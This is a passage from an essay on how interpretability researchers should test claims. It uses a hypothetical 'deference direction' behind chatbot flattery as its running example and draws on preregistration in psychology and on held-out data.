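| Results depend on how researchers measure | Repeat the analysis with another way of extracting directions and another measure of deferring |
| The unit of explanation is itself a hypothesis | Check whether a few neurons, or a larger group of directions, would explain the behaviours better |
| A model may contain information it doesn't use | Change the direction and see whether each behaviour changes |
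| Affecting a behaviour is different from having a known role in it | Say what the direction does, and predict which later activations will change and which won't |
| A list of roles is not yet a mechanism | Find out which components write the direction, which read it, and how they depend on one another |
| Something should stay constant | Look for the same organisation in other models and training runs |

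The fourth principle draws on an experiment with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but a finch with permanent damage to the same region recovers its song. The sudden change also disturbs other regions, which makes the silenced one look more important than it is. In language models, later components can partly make up for a missing attention head, which makes the head look less important than it is. In both cases, the result depends on how the rest of the system reacts.

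A study of mice shows how researchers can work out how parts are organised. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. An interpretability team could run the same test on two components that may back each other up.

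The last principle matters most for unifying claims, and it is also the easiest to abuse. Hu and his co-authors cite evidence that different models can carry out the same algorithm with different components. So if the deference direction is missing from a second chatbot, the team may be right to look for a more abstract similarity. But if the team keeps making its description more abstract, it will eventually reach one that fits every chatbot, such as "the model takes the user's attitude into account". The principles aren't meant as a checklist, and a single study may address only some of them. That's realistic, but it lets a team skip the principle its claim would fail.

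### Rating methods and scoring claims

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three standards in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and on somewhat different data, and predictive if it can be used to predict what will happen in new conditions. They rate four families of methods, including attention maps, which show where a model draws information from, and concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on expert-defined concepts.

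| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders got a low mark partly because of cases like a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

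The ratings are fairly loose, however. Five of the twelve entries are "maybe", and the paper gives no rule for scoring. Probes get a "yes" for reproducibility, although Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed on new kinds of data. A rating for a whole family of methods is also little evidence about a particular claim, since a careful team can test a sparse autoencoder feature on several models.

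Lee's group makes a better argument with the example of a program that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads the program to choose the masculine form might detect doctors or men, and no test on similar data could show which, though a test on a sentence about a female doctor could. Similarly, the deference team needs test cases in which users are annoyed but don't want the chatbot to agree with them.

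Barez and colleagues score individual claims instead of methods. They ask whether a method's importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the mechanism explains, how stable the result is, whether the mechanism really causes the behaviour, and whether the explanation helps people. Part of the causal test is a measure of specificity:

$$\text{specificity}=\frac{\text{effect on the target behaviour}}{\text{total effect on all behaviours tested}}.$$

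The specificity of a unifying claim depends on which behaviours count as the target. Suppose that removing the deference direction lowers each of the six behaviours by 10 percentage points and changes two unrelated behaviours by 1 point each. The specificity is 60/62, or 97%, if all six behaviours count as the target, but only 10/62, or 16%, if flattery alone does. A shared mechanism is supposed to affect all six, so the low figure for flattery does not mean the claim has failed. The team has to name the six in advance, because otherwise it could turn any side effect into a success by adding it to the target.

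### How much unity should count

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers can read and change every number in a network and repeat experiments exactly, yet still don't understand the network. They want an explanation to match the model's computation at each stage as well as its output, which they think separates a real explanation from a just-so story. An explanation that correctly predicted all six deferential behaviours would still fail this standard if its intermediate steps didn't match the model's activations.

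They also adopt a demanding test of whether a pattern represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, be useful to the model, and also be able to mislead it. For example, if the deference direction represents a user's wish for agreement, then inserting it should make the chatbot treat a neutral user as someone who wants agreement.

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a case in which two groups explained how the same small network performed a task. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking above all at simplicity, success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made, and how hard the explanation is to vary.

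They treat unification mathematically as part of how well an explanation predicts the data, not as one of these three, so it can't compensate for poor accuracy. Much like Myrvold, they split the log probability of the data into a part that comes from predicting each finding separately and a part that comes from connecting the findings. If two explanations are equally accurate, as hypotheses A and B were in the earlier example, the one that connects the findings gets no extra credit. This seems right, because a team shouldn't be able to excuse poor predictions by pointing out how many findings its explanation covers.

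Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless want more unifying explanations, because most research on circuits examines one task at a time and ignores parts that several tasks share. Their request is reasonable, but acting on it without stricter tests would encourage more claims like the one about the deference direction.

Requiring an explanation to be hard to vary is a useful addition. An explanation is hard to vary if any small change to it worsens the balance between fit and complexity, much as in Akaike's score. If the team could replace "deference" with "agreeableness" and fit the six findings equally well, its explanation would be easy to vary. Simplicity is harder to apply because researchers don't agree on how to measure it. With sparse autoencoders, switching from counting active features to measuring the length of the whole description removed some unwanted feature splitting. The choice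 of measure may therefore determine whether one broad deference feature counts as simpler than six narrow ones.

### Watching a mechanism form

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that researchers should study how models develop during training, not just the finished model. If a mechanism causes a behaviour, the behaviour shouldn't be common before the mechanism exists. For example, induction heads, the attention heads that let a model continue an earlier pattern, form suddenly early in training, just as the model gets better at learning from its prompt.

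Many things change during training, so timing alone is weak evidence. A better test is to change when the mechanism forms. Angelica Chen and others noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure. They changed when this happened and confirmed that it led to a later jump in the models' grasp of grammar. The deference team could similarly delay the formation of its direction and see whether all six behaviours also appear later.

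However, few outsiders can retrain a commercial chatbot, and a mechanism's history doesn't show what it does now. Models seem to rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise how to do it. A direction could therefore have helped create six behaviours that no longer depend on it.

Biderman and her co-authors also praise a study of the open Pythia models for stating its hypothesis before the experiments. The researchers expected models to be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. Their first experiments found that the order made no difference, but later work with better methods found the expected effect. This may well be good science, but someone attached to a false hypothesis would also keep changing the methods until they got the result they expected. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether the researchers had reasons, independent of the result,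 to prefer the new methods.

### What preregistration did for psychology

Most of these proposals would work better if researchers committed to their hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing the results. Psychologists have tried this on a large scale through preregistration, which means recording both in advance. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

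Anne Scheel and others compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in 2021. The first hypothesis received support in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so ordinary papers probably leave out many failures. Replications account for part of the gap, since more than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, some of which people may already have doubted. But even among the registered reports that tested something new, only 50% supported the first hypothesis. Researchers might also choose registered reports when they are unsure of a hypothesis.

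Preregistration without a journal's commitment has a weaker record. In 2024, Olmo van den Akker and others compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies usually had larger samples, but they didn't report fewer positive results or smaller effects. One possible reason is that researchers often depart from their plans. When Aline Claesen and others checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*, only two followed their plan completely, and nine disclosed none of their changes.

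Researchers need to fix their analysis in advance as well as their hypothesis. In a neuroscience project that Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and others published in 2020, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams analysed the data the same way. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about whether the data supported a hypothesis.

A dispute over one prominent study shows why readers need to check the preregistered plan itself. In 2023, John Protzko and others reported that new findings from four laboratories replicated 86% of the time, and credited practices including preregistration and large samples. Critics found that the researchers had not preregistered the analysis behind this claim, although the paper said they had. The journal retracted the paper in 2024. The retraction removed what had looked like some of the best evidence that preregistration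 works, but it doesn't show that preregistration fails.

Aba Szollosi and others made the more basic objection in 2020 that preregistration can't make up for a weak theory. For example, the deference team could register the prediction that its direction will be active when users mention their jobs. If the deference explanation doesn't imply this, a correct prediction would be little evidence for the explanation.

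The record favours registered reports over preregistration alone. A dated plan would probably be even weaker evidence in interpretability than in psychology. Psychologists may need weeks to recruit volunteers, but anyone can run many experiments on an open AI model in an afternoon and write the prediction that evening, after seeing the results. A prediction would be more convincing if it were tested on a model the team couldn't yet use when making it, or with prompts that another group wrote and kept private.

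### Why early research needs freedom

Strict standards could do harm in a young field. Nobody is sure what the basic parts of a language model are, so a team that commits early may choose the wrong ones. Gallese noticed mirror neurons while preparing a different experiment, without having predicted them. Scheel and others similarly argued in 2021 that their fellow psychologists often test hypotheses before they have clear concepts or good measurements, and should spend more time on exploration and description. A demanding test at this stage could also lead researchers to abandon a good idea because the first measurement was bad, as nearly happened with the Pythia prediction. And preregistration is of little use to someone who doesn't yet have a hypothesis.

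These are good arguments for letting people explore, but not for presenting the results as a test. Researchers can explore freely if they label the work as exploratory and set some data aside. The deference team could check its 200 candidates against three of the findings, choose one, and only then check it against the other three. If a meaningless candidate fits each finding by luck half the time, it would pass the second stage one time in eight. When the team used all six findings to choose, it had a 96% chance of finding a perfect match among meaningless candidates. If the criterion were stricter, so that a meaningless candidate fit each finding only a quarter of the time, the chosen candidate would pass the second stage by luck one time in 64.

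The three reserved findings can already be published, as long as the team hasn't seen how its candidates respond to them. Aamir and Bin Adil reserved half of their questions in much the same way. Reserving a whole model works better than reserving extra prompts, because new prompts from the same source tend to repeat the same accidental patterns. The reserved model should come from a different company, since two chatbots from one company may share training data.

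If journals treat exploratory work as second-rate, researchers will be tempted to disguise it as a test instead of labelling it exploratory. Journals could reduce this temptation by publishing good papers that are labelled as exploratory.

### Several levels, and tools that simply work

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct description, and they give an example from biology. Biologists can treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one explanation, or explain the firing itself in terms of channels in the cell's surface. Neither level is more real than the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that what counts as a good explanation depends on how much precision its user needs.

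This objection is strong against anyone who insists on one true list of parts, but it does less to protect a particular unifying claim. If six behaviours share a signal that feeds six separate circuits, "one mechanism" and "six mechanisms" could both be correct. Researchers can still test each description, because the first predicts that changing the shared signal will affect all six behaviours, and the second predicts that changing one circuit will affect one behaviour. If a test fails, they shouldn't switch to the other description and count the original claim as a success.

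A further, pragmatic objection is that researchers may not need a true theory at all. In 2025 Neel Nanda and others argued that interpretability researchers should choose practical tasks that stand in for their real goals and judge methods by the results. The history of aviation gives this view some support, because the Wright brothers used wind tunnel measurements of lift and drag to build an aeroplane well before there was a full theory of flight. Biderman and colleagues tell this story to show why theory matters, but it also shows how far careful measurement can go without a full theory. A direction that reliably makes a chatbot flatter users less is useful even if nobody knows what it represents. Practical tests can also expose methods that look good only on the field's own measures.

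Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative about other situations only if it depends on something those situations share. For example, after researchers change a fact stored in a model, the model may still give the old answer when someone rephrases the question. Joshi and colleagues accept that some uses need less understanding than others. Steering may work with a whole group of related concepts, while editing a single fact requires separating it from related facts. Biderman and colleagues also accept that developers sometimes need quick fixes, but point out that a fix without a theory does little to help developers predict the next failure.

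The pragmatic view is right about tools. A developer who has tested the deference direction on all six behaviours can use it for those six without believing that one mechanism explains them. The explanation matters when a seventh behaviour appears or the company trains a new version of the chatbot, because the earlier tests didn't cover either case.
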